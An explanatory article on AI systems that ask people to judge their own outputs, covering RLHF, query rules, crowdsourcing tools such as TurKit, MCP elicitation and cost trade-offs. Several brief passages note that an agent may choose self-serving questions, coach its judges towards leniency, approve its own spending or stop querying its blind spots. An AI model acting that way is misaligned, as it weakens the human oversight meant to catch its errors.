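# AI systems that ask people to judge their own outputs

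## What it means for an AI system to request human judgement

In human computation, a program breaks a problem into small questions, sends them to people, and assembles the answers into a result. Law and von Ahn (2011), in *Human Computation*, trace the practice to the time when "computer" was a job title. Three astronomers calculated the path of Halley's Comet in 1758, and a 1938 project employed more than 450 people unskilled in mathematics to calculate mathematical tables from written instructions. As an early form of quality control, some projects had two people do the same calculation and a third compare the results.

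The modern version runs over the web, often through crowdsourcing, which means offering tasks to anyone who answers an open call. Law and von Ahn distinguish crowdsourcing from human computation, which can also use a closed, hired staff. For them, the distinguishing feature of human computation is explicit control, in which an algorithm determines which operations the problem needs, who performs each one, and how. On a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters post tasks and pay for them, and workers choose which to take. *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) defines requesters as individuals, groups or organizations. An AI system can now fill the same role by posting questions about its own outputs, collecting the answers, and using them to track its error rate or to improve.

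### The loop, in one example

A service that writes 10,000 summaries a day might be able to afford only 300 human judgements a day. If each summary needs three workers, those judgements cover 100 summaries, or 1% of the total. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, the service produces 200 bad ones a day, and a random sample of 100 will contain about two of them.

The loop starts when the system writes a summary. It then applies a query rule to decide whether to ask people about it. If so, it posts a request containing the question, the source text, the summary, a price, a deadline and the number of answers wanted. It may post to a crowdsourcing platform or, more recently, to a service that an agent can call like any other software tool. Workers send back judgements, which may be ratings, comparisons, yes-or-no answers or corrections. Because workers disagree and make mistakes, the system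 combines several judgements into one verdict per summary. It uses the verdicts to estimate how often it goes wrong across all 10,000 summaries, which is sound only if it recorded how it picked the ones it asked about. It might then hold back one type of summary, change its instructions, or train on the corrections, and later summaries come from the altered system. Faults early in the loop carry through to the end. For example, if three workers misread a vague question in the same way, they will agree with one another, and the system will treat their agreement as strong evidence when it combines their judgements.

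The best-known use of such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Workers usually see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then use many of these comparisons to train the model.

Training requires far more scores than people could supply, so RLHF usually uses a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human judgements. It gives each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. In the standard form, the probability that a worker prefers output A to output B is $\sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is higher by 2. The reward model can then score outputs that no person has seen, but it reproduces the workers' mistakes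 and is least reliable on outputs unlike the ones they saw.

### Who decides what is asked

Ordinary RLHF relies heavily on human judgement, but the model does not request it. A developer chooses the prompts, hires the workers, writes the question and decides when to stop collecting answers. A fixed program might instead apply a rule such as "send every summary with stated confidence below 0.7 to three workers". A developer wrote the rule, but the program uses it to select summaries while the service runs, and nobody reviews the selection. An agent, meaning a model that plans and calls tools in pursuit of a goal, can also decide whether to ask at all, write the question, set the workers' pay, and stop when the answers look sufficient.

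An AI system requests human judgement when a computation inside it selects one of its own outputs and sends a person a question about that output's quality, and the answer affects the system's estimate of its errors or its later behaviour. This fairly narrow definition includes both fixed programs and agents but excludes a developer's campaign to collect judgements. An auditor can read a fixed program's rule and work out which outputs it will miss, but an agent's choice of question is itself a model output and can be wrong or self-serving like any other.

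A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer collects real judgements, but it does not meet this definition because the users choose which answers to rate. It would meet the definition if a program displayed the button only where the model's confidence was low. Law and von Ahn make a similar distinction for projects in which volunteers carry mobile sensors. They count a volunteer who decides where and when to record as doing human computation, but not one who merely carries the device. By the same reasoning, the time a reader spends on a summary is a record of behaviour, not a judgement of the summary.

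Approval prompts are harder to classify. When a coding agent asks its user whether it may delete a directory, the system chooses the moment and the question concerns its own proposed action, but the user is giving permission. The exchange counts as a request for judgement only if the system also keeps the answers as evidence about the quality of its proposals. That evidence is ambiguous, because a "yes" might mean that the action is right, that the risk is tolerable, or that the user has stopped reading the prompts.

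When one model grades another, no person answers, so there is no human computation, even though the grades can be very good. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reviews work in which an agent judged coding agents on 55 AI-development tasks by examining their whole process, not only the final result. The agent judge did about as well as human evaluators and agreed with their collective verdict more closely than any single evaluator did. That comparison still needed the collective human verdict as its standard. A grading model becomes part of a requesting system once it passes some of its cases on to people.

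An agent that pays someone to collect a parcel is a requester, and the person is a worker, but the worker isn't judging an AI output. The distinction is less clear if the agent pays the worker to visit a shop and confirm the agent's claim that it has closed. The worker's answer is then a judgement of that claim, even though the task also involves a trip.

### What a requesting system needs

Kamar (2016), in *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, describes the reasoning such a system must do. It needs a self-assessment model, which predicts where the machine is likely to fail, and a model of its human helpers, which covers what they can do, when they are available and what they cost. An optimisation step then uses both models to request help only when it is worth the cost. For the summary service, self-assessment might be a confidence score on each summary. The score is useful to the extent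 that it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the summaries marked 90% likely to be correct are correct. The model of helpers is harder to build because, as Kamar notes, "human helpers do not come with a specification", and task design, pay and training all change how people answer.

Kamar's worked example is CrowdSynth, a system she and co-workers tested on Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify images of celestial objects. Automated vision software supplied 453 features for each image. CrowdSynth learned from these features and past answers to predict the accuracy of the machine's analysis and of each volunteer. It then compared the long-term value of one more opinion on an image with the immediate cost of getting it.

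That comparison can go wrong if the system looks only one answer ahead. Suppose four people have called a galaxy a spiral and the majority decides. A fifth answer cannot change the result, so the system would see no value in it and stop asking, even though five more answers could change the result. The number of possible answer sequences grows exponentially as the system looks further ahead, so Kamar and Horvitz built a planning algorithm that works from a sample of them. CrowdSynth reached the original project's best accuracy with 47% of the workers, and on a fixed budget its gains were 2.4 times those of assigning workers at random.

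These savings are large, but the conditions were favourable. Galaxy Zoo had a long record of past answers to learn from, and each image has a true classification. A new summary service has no such record, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a summary leaves out something important. Kamar describes a follow-up, CrowdExplorer, that addresses the missing record by learning about its workers while it is already using them.

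Kamar also gives a reason for letting the machine start the exchange. In earlier experiments on agents learning how to act, a teacher watched the learner continuously and stepped in when advice seemed useful. This helped the learner a good deal, but no human teacher could keep up that level of attention. Kamar and colleagues instead had the learner ask for advice, and the teacher checked its decisions at those points. The learner improved about as much, and the teacher had to watch less.

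### Two problems that Kittur and colleagues kept apart

Three years before Kamar's account, Kittur and colleagues covered the same topic in a research agenda for paid crowd work. The agenda lists twelve research areas and treats "crowds guiding AIs" and "AIs guiding crowds" as separate ones. In the first, people train, supervise and supplement software. In the second, software identifies which pieces of work still need improving, assigns them to the workers most likely to improve them, and may also tutor those workers.

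A requesting system does both at once, which creates a risk that neither has alone, because the software that learns from the judgements also chooses the questions. If the summary service has a blind spot for misattributed quotations, for example, and chooses its queries based on its own confidence, it will send out few summaries with that fault and receive few corrections. Kittur and colleagues sketched a cycle joining the two areas, in which software steers people towards tasks and then uses their answers to automate the simpler ones. They also wanted workers to be able to raise exceptions and halt the process, which a system with blind spots badly needs. They surveyed 104 workers in the United States and India, who were less excited by crowds guiding AIs than by any of the other eleven areas, perhaps because they might be training their replacements.

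Software can change the quality of the work a crowd submits. *More than a Judge* (2026) studied 20 people who tested software applications. Agents that had previously only scored the testers' reports also gave them feedback. The testers' revised reports improved, and so did their first reports on a new task. The study was small, and the agents were coaching people on their own work. A system that coaches people who judge the system's work could also unintentionally teach them to be lenient.

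### A program that questioned its own beliefs

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) is an early case of a machine-run loop. The program began reading the web around the clock in January 2010. It extracts facts, which its developers call beliefs, and uses them to learn how to extract more. By 2014 it had 70 million beliefs under consideration, at different levels of confidence, according to *NELL* (Hruschka, 2014). Errors compound in this design. NELL's developers later described how it came to treat phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as names of sports positions, and had no easy way to detect the mistake.

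People checked only a few of the program's beliefs. The developers limited this to five minutes a day so that the program would not depend on people. In 2012 researchers at the Federal University of São Carlos in Brazil proposed sending the questions to web communities instead, an approach they called conversing learning.

Pedro, Appel and Hruschka (2013), in *Autonomously Reviewing and Validating the Knowledge Base of a Never-Ending Learning System*, describe Prophet, the component of NELL that predicts missing facts. Prophet treats the stored beliefs as a network. Basketball connects to the Milwaukee Bucks and the Bucks connect to the NBA, so basketball may belong with the NBA. In their example, Prophet adds such a link only if the two ends share at least ten neighbours or if all the expected kinds of path between them exist. Otherwise, it flags the beliefs along the path as doubtful. In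 one illustrative case, those beliefs are that Cristiano Ronaldo plays soccer and that he plays in the NBA.

A second component, SS-Crowd, turns a flagged belief into a plain question and posts it on Yahoo! Answers, a public question site, as an ordinary user would. It classifies each reply as approving or rejecting the belief, gives extra weight to the reply the community picked as best, and returns a single result to the learning system. The extra weight does not depend on how often the answerer had been right.

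Prophet uses thresholds to select the questions, and the answers return to the program, so NELL meets the definition as a fixed program. The design also shows how easily a system can ask the wrong question. Prophet flagged a path from baseball through the Cardinals to the NFL, the American football league. Both facts on the path are true, because a baseball team and a football team are both called the Cardinals, but the conclusion is false. A person asked about each fact separately would correctly confirm both.

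The people who answered did not know that a machine was asking. Pedro and colleagues chose this because they hoped for more natural answers, and it meant that members of the public did checking work for a research project without knowing it. Even earlier, in *Thoughts on Watson?* (Troutner and Kisiel, 2011), an exchange in an online discussion group, Kisiel wrote that NELL's developers still planned to feed replies from Twitter back into NELL as human feedback.

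### Why ask people at all

NELL had no cheaper alternative to human judges, but a summary service today can have a language model judge all 10,000 summaries for a small fraction of what the workers cost. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such judges as close to human quality on many open-ended tasks, and notes that their verdicts already serve as reward signals in training. This change has also affected research on crowd work. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio, 2025) examined 250 articles from the field's main conference and found that "crowd" and "worker" had stopped appearing together in titles and abstracts by 2023. It also reports concern that workers now use language models to complete their tasks, in which case a requester pays human rates for a model's judgement.

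People are still needed in part to check the models that judge outputs. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday online tasks, uses a model to decide whether an agent succeeded. To tune that model's instructions, *ClawBench* ran it on a set of cases that people had already decided, edited the rules case by case where it disagreed with them, and ran the whole set again to catch new mistakes. Agreement on that set will somewhat overstate the judge's reliability, because the edits were fitted to those cases. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, had one human evaluator review its judge agents on 15 sampled tasks, looking first at the overall criteria and then at the individual verdicts. A review this small can expose a badly broken judge, but it provides little evidence about rare errors and none about how far a second evaluator would have agreed.

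Another reason to ask people is that a model can make mistakes without giving any sign of them. In *What Can Crowd Computing Do for the Next Generation of AI Systems?*, Gadiraju and Yang (2020) discuss "unknown unknowns", errors that arise because a concept is missing from a model or thinly represented in it. A model judge with similar training may well lack the same concept and so pass the faulty summary with full confidence. Researchers have used crowds to find such errors, but Gadiraju and Yang consider the usual method, one example at a time, inefficient and limited in what it can repair.

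Some questions are about human opinion itself. A model can only predict whether a summary will be clear to its readers. Kamar's *Hybrid Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2016) anticipated a division of labour between people and models, suggesting that crowd evaluations could show what people care about and so guide the design of measures that simulate their judgement. For the summary service, the natural arrangement is to have a model judge every summary, collect a few hundred human judgements a day to check how far the model can be trusted, and combine the two statistically.

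## How a program puts a question to a person

A program that calls ordinary software usually gets a reply within seconds, at almost no cost, and can try again if the call fails. Calling a person is slower and less certain. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) reports response times for 2,648 one-cent tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The first answer took four minutes on average, and for 82% of the tasks it took between 30 seconds and five minutes. Larger jobs take much longer. *Tendem* (Chernyshev, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a median wait of 2.6 hours before work began at Tendem, a service run by the data-labelling company Toloka.

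Answers also vary from person to person, and some never come. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) add in *Human Tool* that people can refuse or negotiate, and that their attention is limited. Repeating a question costs money again and may bring a different answer. A program that asks people therefore has to record the answers it has paid for, and be able to stop for hours and resume where it left off.

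### What a request contains

To judge whether a summary is accurate, a worker needs the whole article, in the version the system summarised. If the system shows only the passages it rated as relevant, it hides the ones it overlooked. The worker also needs the instructions the system was given, because omitting a detail is not an error in a summary limited to 50 words. The page should leave out the system's confidence score, any model judge's verdict and other workers' answers, since each could sway the worker. Little and colleagues saw a similar effect when they had workers decipher blurred text in turn, each building on earlier guesses. A poor early guess could mislead the later workers.

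The answer format determines what the program can do with a reply. A yes or no is easy to count but does not show where the fault is. Workers can point out the fault in free text, but those replies are hard to count. A short list of choices with a box for the faulty words gives the program answers it can count and the location of the fault. The list should include "cannot tell", since workers without that option will guess.

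On Mechanical Turk, a requester can ask for several answers to one task, and the platform gets each one from a different worker. The price should depend on how long the work takes. The requester also needs to set two time limits, one for how long the request stays open and one for how long a worker has to finish after accepting it. Required qualifications, such as knowing a language or passing a test, keep out people who can't do the task, but each added requirement shrinks the pool of workers and probably lengthens the wait.

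A price per answer does not cap total spending, because a faulty program can keep posting questions. The spending limit therefore has to cover all requests together, and the program should not be able to raise it.

The following request, with an invented article, is for one of the 100 summaries that the example service has judged each day.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Summary 04417, 7 October, first posting |
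| Title | Check a short news summary against its article (about 2 minutes) |
| Answers wanted | 3, from different workers |
| Price | $0.50 per answer |
| Time limits | Open for 6 hours; 15 minutes to finish after accepting |
| Qualifications | Fluent English; a pass on a short practice test |
| Spending limit | $1.50 for this request; $150 a day for all requests |
| If time runs out | Keep the answers received, repost once for the missing ones, then record "not judged" |
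| Stored but not shown | Article and model versions, the system's confidence, and the probability with which the query rule picked this summary |

The worker sees this page:

> An AI system wrote the summary below and posted this task. It had to summarise the article in at most 50 words, for people who will not read the article.
>
> Article: Millbrook council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to end free parking in the town centre. From 1 March, drivers will pay $1.50 an hour between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Councillor Dana Reeve, who proposed the charge, expects it to raise about $400,000 a year for bus services. Tom Okafor, who runs a bakery on Station Street, told the meeting that the charge "will empty the high street by summer". The council will review the scheme after a year.
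>
> Summary: Millbrook council has voted to charge drivers $1.50 an hour to park in the town centre from 1 March. The charge should raise about $400,000 a year for buses. Councillor Dana Reeve warned that it "will empty the high street by summer".
>
> Question: Does the summary contain an error? Use only the article, not what you know or can look up.
>
> - No error.
> - Minor error: something is wrong, but it would not mislead a reader about who did or said what, or about an amount, a date or an outcome.
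> - Serious error: it would mislead a reader about one of those things.
> - Cannot tell.
>
> If you found an error, copy the wrong words from the summary and the words from the article that show the mistake.

The right answer is "serious error", because the baker made the remark and Reeve proposed the charge. A worker who saw only the summary would have little reason to doubt it, since the quotation and the councillor are both real. Asking for the words that show the mistake lets the program check that they appear in the article. If the task does take two minutes, $0.50 pays $15 an hour. At that price, 300 answers a day cost $150 before any platform fee. A 2,000-word article would need a higher price.

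### From draft to payment

After the query rule picks a summary, the program fills in the request and checks that the article is complete and that the day's budget can cover it. It then posts the request and stores the identifier that the platform returns. Workers can accept the task or skip it. When an answer comes in, the program checks that it is usable, for instance that the copied words occur in the summary. It then pays the worker, sends the answer to be combined with the others, and closes the request when it has enough answers. Payment should not depend on whether the worker agreed with the system, since a worker who finds an unexpected error has done what the request was for.

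When the time limit passes, the program may have two answers out of three, or none. It can repost the request, perhaps at a higher price, or give up. It must not count silence as approval. It also can't safely drop the unjudged summaries from its figures, because workers probably skip long and technical articles more often, and the system may well make more mistakes on those. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's platform, treats missing approvals similarly. In its examples, a program sends a reminder after four hours and asks someone more senior after 24. If a seven-day limit expires without a reply, the program reports an error and does not go ahead.

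The program should record different kinds of refusal separately. A worker who chooses "cannot tell" has read the material, so that answer may point to a bad question or an unclear article, whereas a worker who abandons the task may only have found the pay too low.

A crash can do more damage than either. Suppose the program posts 100 requests for three answers each, collects half the answers and then loses power. If it restarts with no record of what it posted, it will buy all 300 answers again.

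### How TurKit avoids buying an answer twice

TurKit, a toolkit built by Little and colleagues, lets a programmer write a question to Mechanical Turk as if it were an ordinary function call. The script runs from the top until it needs an answer that has not arrived. It then stops on purpose, which Little and colleagues call crashing, and TurKit restarts it from the top after a set interval. Rerunning the quick steps adds little delay. The programmer marks each step that must not repeat with the word `once`. When a marked step succeeds, TurKit saves its result in a database and returns it on every later run instead of repeating the step.

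For the Millbrook request, the script would mark two steps, posting the task and fetching the answers. On the first run, the script posts the task, TurKit saves the task's identifier, and the script crashes because nobody has answered yet. On the next run, TurKit returns the saved identifier, so the script checks for answers without posting the task again. It crashes and reruns until all three answers are in. TurKit then saves the answers, and the script moves on to combining them. If the power fails after that, the next run gets the identifier and the answers from the database and spends no money.

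TurKit keeps its saved results in an ordered list, and the third marked step in a run receives the third result. The script must therefore reach its marked steps in the same order every time. A script that picks 100 summaries at random would pick a different 100 on the rerun and could attach the saved answers to the wrong summaries. Marking the random choice with `once` too prevents this. TurKit compares each step with its record and stops if they differ, but it cannot catch every mismatch. In an example from Little and colleagues, a programmer swaps two identically worded random draws between runs, and each receives the other's number. Users found this hard to remember, so Little and colleagues changed the random-number function to give the same sequence on every run.

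The problem is worse when a script uses a language model, because the model may word a question differently each time. Unless the script also saves the wording, its records can pair the answers with a question that no worker saw.

Waiting for one answer at a time would make 100 requests very slow. TurKit's `fork` command lets a script leave a branch that is waiting and start the next, so the script can post all 100 requests in a single run. The `join` command makes the script wait until every branch has finished. TurKit also includes a voting function that buys three answers and buys more only if they disagree.

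Little and colleagues reported on 20 scripts from a year of use, which together collected 29,731 answers for $364.85, or a little over a cent each. The largest script posted 956 tasks, and rerunning it took 10.6 seconds, less than almost any wait for a worker. But each rerun replays the whole record, which grows with every task. At 100 requests a day, the summary service would pass 956 tasks in ten days, so it would do better to start a new record each morning. Little and colleagues considered TurKit fast enough for many prototypes but doubted that it would scale to many production systems. They also considered saving the program's exact state at each pause, which would avoid the replay, but the saved state would include the code, so a programmer could not fix a mistake in the script while it waited for answers. TurKit allows such fixes as long as the marked steps keep their order.

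TurKit records a step in its database after the step succeeds. If the machine fails after the platform accepts a task but before TurKit records it, TurKit will post the task again. A platform can prevent this duplicate by letting requesters attach their own identifier to a task and rejecting a second task with the same identifier.

Current agent software uses much the same method. On Cloudflare's platform, model-written code can pause before a tool call that needs a person's approval. Once the person approves, the code runs again from the start, replays the completed calls from a saved log, and then makes the approved call.

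### Services that an agent can call

With TurKit, a programmer has to write the script, but an agent can now reach people directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools. The agent chooses a tool, the application running the agent (the client) sends the call, and the tool's provider (the server) returns a result. The protocol doesn't require that result to come from software alone, so a server can pass the request to a person. Some services, such as RentAHuman, send people on errands for agents, while others have people answer questions.

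Archestra's *MCP-Human* documents a small server, mainly a proof of concept, that posts questions on Mechanical Turk. Its `askHuman` tool takes a question and, optionally, a title, a description, a price and an expiry time. The price defaults to five cents and the expiry time to one hour. If a worker answers in time, the agent receives the answer. Otherwise it receives the task's identifier, which it can use to check again later. The server uses Mechanical Turk's free test environment until its operator changes a setting to post real tasks.

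This tool would not support much of the Millbrook request. It handles only plain text, so the agent would have to paste the article and the summary into the question. Each task collects one answer, so three answers would take three tasks, and the same worker might do all of them. The documented settings don't include worker qualifications or a limit on total spending. At the default price, a worker who spent two minutes reading carefully for each task would earn $1.50 an hour.

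Rapidata, a company that sells human feedback on AI outputs, offers an interface closer to what the summary service needs. A program can use it to have workers compare, classify or rank outputs, write free text, or select words. Selecting words looks well suited to marking the faulty part of a summary. The program can choose workers by country, language or demographic group, and it can stop collecting answers once they are clear enough. Rapidata advises against using the service when replies must arrive in under a second. Programs connect through a Python library or a web interface, and the company provides instructions for coding agents on how to write the connecting program. An agent could thus leave the choice of summaries to a fixed program, which is easier to audit.

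Tendem takes whole jobs rather than single questions. According to Toloka's description of its MCP server, reproduced in the directory Glama, the agent creates a task by sending a text description, then checks its status until a price appears, which can take ten minutes. After the agent approves the price, a human expert does the work, which may take hours, and the agent keeps checking until it can fetch the result. The agent can cancel at any point, but Toloka gives no refund after approval.

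The agent approves prices by calling a tool, so it can approve the price of its own request unless the client stops it and asks the user. Waiting for approval therefore doesn't reliably prevent overspending, and a cautious account owner would put the spending limit on the account or in the client. The owner supplies an access key when installing the server, and PyPI's *tendem-mcp* gives setup instructions for Claude, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode.

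Tendem's own AI agent does most of the routine work, and a human expert supervises, corrects and completes it. A verdict on a summary could therefore be one that another model drafted and a person approved, which is weaker evidence than a worker's independent reading.

Toloka ran its own evaluation of Tendem. Chernyshev and colleagues commissioned 94 tasks modelled on paid freelance work, such as collecting business contacts, building dashboards and writing market research. They gave each task to Tendem, to a freelancer hired through Upwork, and to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A human rater graded the results without knowing which was which.

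| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Rated bad | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Median total time | 16.4 hours | 35.0 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | subscription |
| Average price | $69.20 | $48.00 | subscription |

Tendem cost less than Upwork on a typical task but more on average, because a few tasks needed a lot of expert time. The gap in quality across the 94 tasks is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The design is weaker, because only one rater graded each task, with spot checks on many, and Toloka recruited the raters from its own professional network. Toloka generally hired the cheapest Upwork freelancer with a job-success score above 80%, or a promising newcomer, so the results do not show how Tendem compares with the better freelancers there. The AI comparison dates from November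 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Toloka published the tasks and every system's output, so outsiders can grade them again. But none of the tasks asked anyone to judge an AI system's work, so the evaluation is little evidence of how well Tendem would judge summaries.

### How a tool asks its user for input

MCP also lets a server ask the client's user a question, which the standard calls elicitation. If the summary service were itself an MCP server, offering other applications a tool that summarises articles, it could ask the person who requested a summary whether a doubtful quotation is right.

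Under the July 2026 version of the standard, a server may ask a person a question only in reply to a client that is calling a tool, reading a resource or fetching a prompt (Model Context Protocol, *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, 2026). The summary service could ask its question while it was still working on the order, but it could not ask an hour later how the summary had turned out.

The client calls the summarising tool. The server replies that it needs input and encloses the question, along with a string that records where it stopped. That reply ends the call, and no connection stays open. The client shows the question to the user, collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer and the unchanged string. The server reads the string and finishes the summary. Caldeira (2026) explains in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* that earlier systems often held a connection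 open while the user thought, with the half-finished work in one machine's memory. An idle timeout or a routine software update could destroy that work. Under the new method, any copy of the server can resume the work if the string holds everything it needs.

Because the string passes through the client, a dishonest client could alter it. If an altered string could do real harm, the server has to sign or encrypt the string so that changes can be detected. The standard also recommends including an expiry time, the user's identity and a fingerprint of the original call. These measures prevent a user from attaching an old answer to a different call, but the same string can still arrive twice before it expires. A service that counts judgements therefore needs its own record of which strings it has used, or one user's judgement could be counted several times.

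Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) limits the question to a simple form with text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and choices from a list, which is enough for the Millbrook question. The user can submit the form, decline it or dismiss it, and only a submitted form contains a judgement. A server may set default answers, and the standard encourages clients to fill them in before the user sees the form. This could distort the results, because approval is the easiest response when "no error" is already selected. To get honest judgements, a service should set no default.

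The server may never receive a reply, because the client might not send the call again. If an answer is incomplete, the server may repeat the question. Caldeira advises clients to cap the number of rounds so that a faulty server cannot question a user indefinitely.

For waits of hours, MCP has a separate extension called Tasks. The server returns an identifier straight away, and the client checks back until the task has finished, failed or been cancelled. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the redesigned extension no longer has a command for listing tasks, so a client that loses an identifier cannot look it up that way. MCP's guidance for the extension is to store identifiers where they will survive a crash.

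The same revision brings back the problem TurKit addressed. If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the client loses the call and must send it again as a new one. A server that had already posted the question on Mechanical Turk would then buy a second answer, unless it recognised the repeat. Tendem's server has a tool for listing tasks, so an agent can check which tasks it has already ordered before it creates another.

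### Describing people to an agent

The model of human helpers that Kamar described could take the form that Tang and colleagues offer, a profile of each person's capabilities, information and authority. Capabilities are what the person can do, such as exercise judgement or act in the physical world. Information is what the person knows, including private preferences. Authority covers the decisions that need the person's approval. In the summary service, a crowd worker has the capability to compare two texts, a local reporter has the information to spot a wrong name, and an editor has the authority to withdraw a summary.

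Tang and colleagues tested the idea with 32 people, of whom 16 planned trips and 16 outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with each version of an assistant. Both versions used GPT-4o and the same software tools. In one, the person led and the assistant helped. In the other, the assistant had the person's profile, broke the task into steps and called on the person where the profile suggested their input would help.

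The travel plans met more of their requirements when the assistant led (an average accuracy of 86.7% against 72.7%). A language model scored the assistant-led story outlines higher, at an average of 68.4 against 58.6, and the 20 people who compared outlines also preferred them. Participants reported less mental effort on the assistant-led stories (70.6 against 87.9 on the study's scale), but the difference for travel was not statistically significant.

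These results support letting software decide when to involve a person, at least when the person is already there. The only person available in each session was a user working on their own task, so the system never had to choose between people, find a stranger, set a price for their help or wait for them. The assistant-led version also guided participants step by step, which left some feeling "carried along". Several credited that guidance for the improvement, so the study cannot show how much the profiles contributed.

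The profiles came from a questionnaire in which participants described themselves. That is reasonable for holiday preferences, since nobody knows those better than the participants. But a hired worker who gets more work by claiming more skill has a reason to exaggerate, so the summary service would need to test any capability it relied on.

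## Choosing which outputs to ask about

The summary service can afford judgements on about 100 of its 10,000 daily summaries, so its query rule has to weigh what an answer is worth against what it costs. Suppose that a serious error costs the service $20 once readers see it, that three workers together catch 90% of such errors, and that their three answers cost 90 cents. (The task would have to be quicker than the Millbrook one, which cost $1.50.) Let *p* be the probability that a summary contains a serious error, *d* the share of errors that workers catch, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the price of the answers. Asking pays when

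$$p \times d \times L > c$$

For a summary with a 10% chance of error, asking is worth 0.10 × 0.90 × $20 = $1.80, twice the $0.90 price, so the system asks. At a 4% chance, asking is worth $0.72, less than the price, so the system publishes without asking. The break-even chance of error is 5%, or about 8% at the Millbrook price.

The service could also withhold a doubtful summary without asking anyone. Suppose withholding a sound summary costs $5, because a reader who wanted it gets nothing. The table below gives the expected cost of each choice. The cost of asking includes the workers' pay and the loss from errors they miss, but not the cost of false alarms.

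| Chance of error | Publish | Ask three workers | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $0.80 | $0.98 | $4.80 |
| 10% | $2.00 | $1.10 | $4.50 |
| 70% | $14.00 | $2.30 | $1.50 |

Withholding the output becomes the best choice above about 59%, so asking people is worthwhile only between 5% and 59%. Outside that range, their answers are too unlikely to change what the system should do.

If more summaries fall in that range than the budget covers, the system should rank them by expected saving, not by the chance of error alone. For example, if an error in a drug dose costs $500 and an error in a football score costs $5, checking a medical summary with a 1% chance of error saves an expected $4.50, while checking a football summary with a 10% chance saves an expected 45 cents.

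### A captioning system that paid for corrections

Kamar and Manikonda (2017), in *Complementing the Execution of AI Systems with Human Computation*, applied this kind of calculation to photo-captioning software whose captions were unsatisfactory 66% of the time. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned one cent for checking each caption and four cents more for writing a new version. Workers who rejected a caption corrected it. Those who approved it wrote a different one that was just as good, so that approving would not be less work than rejecting.

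If enough workers approved the original caption, the user got it. Otherwise, other workers wrote new captions for eight cents each, and further workers voted on all the human captions at one cent a vote. With three workers checking the original, two writing new captions and three votes on each of the five human captions, an image costs 15 cents if the original passes and 46 cents if it fails.

Kamar and Manikonda chose the number of workers at each step, and the share of approvals needed, to maximise

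$$\text{net utility} = P(\text{satisfactory caption}) \times \text{value of a satisfactory caption} - \text{cost of workers}$$

The researchers collected answers for 1,000 images and replayed them to simulate each possible setting. When a satisfactory caption was worth $6, the best setting had about 1.5 times the net utility of the software alone. Answers for five images were enough to find a good setting. Correcting the software's captions gave better results than writing new ones.

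The system used the same setting for every image, which made sense when two-thirds of the captions were poor. The summary service has an error rate of 2%, so checking an average summary would cost 90 cents and save 36. The service needs a separate estimate for each summary, and past judgements can help provide one. Kamar and Manikonda used five workers' verdicts on each of 10,000 captions to train a model that predicted whether a given worker would approve a caption. When the model used signals from inside the captioning software, such as how confidently it had recognised objects, it did better than chance but worse than asking a second worker. When it also had a profile of the worker whose verdict it was predicting, it did as well as asking a second worker.

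### Why an overconfident system stops asking

Kamar and Manikonda trained that model on a random sample of images. A system that learns only from the outputs it chose to ask about can stay wrong about the rest. Suppose summaries containing quotations have a 10% chance of serious error, but the system estimates 1%. It values a check at 18 cents instead of the true $1.80, so it doesn't buy one. If 500 of the day's summaries contain quotations, about 50 go out with serious errors, and workers would have caught 45 of them.

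Underconfidence is easier to correct than overconfidence. An underconfident system wastes money asking people to judge good summaries, but their answers show that it was too cautious. An overconfident system doesn't get this correction because it doesn't ask about the bad summaries it considers safe. A query rule based on confidence therefore requires reasonable calibration, which the system can check only by asking about summaries it considers safe.

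A system can check its low error estimates with few human judgments. Suppose it sends workers 50 random summaries from those it gave a 1% chance of containing an error. If that estimate is right, the workers will most likely find no errors. If the true chance is 10%, they will find four or five on average, and the chance that they find none is under 1%. The system also needs some randomly chosen outputs to estimate its overall error rate, because a batch picked for being doubtful contains more errors than the day's output as a whole.

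*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot trained to estimate from a user's replies how satisfied the user was, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the estimate fell below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. Hancock and colleagues compared this rule with asking whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say, and found that the chatbot's confidence was a poor guide to when it should ask.

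At its best overall setting, the confidence rule flagged 99% of the chatbot's bad replies, but only 39% of the replies it flagged were bad, so the chatbot would have asked constantly. When at least half of the flagged replies had to be bad, the rule caught only 4% of the bad replies. A satisfaction classifier trained on just 1,000 rated examples caught 84% of them, and 84% of the replies it flagged were bad.

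Part of the gap arises because many chat replies can be equally good, so low confidence in any one of them need not mean that it is bad. The classifier also used the user's reaction, and a reaction like "What are you talking about?" is strong evidence of a mistake. The summary service has no such reaction to use before it publishes. Hancock and colleagues also left out replies that workers had rated 2 out of 5, which removed some borderline cases and probably made the classifier look better than it would in use.

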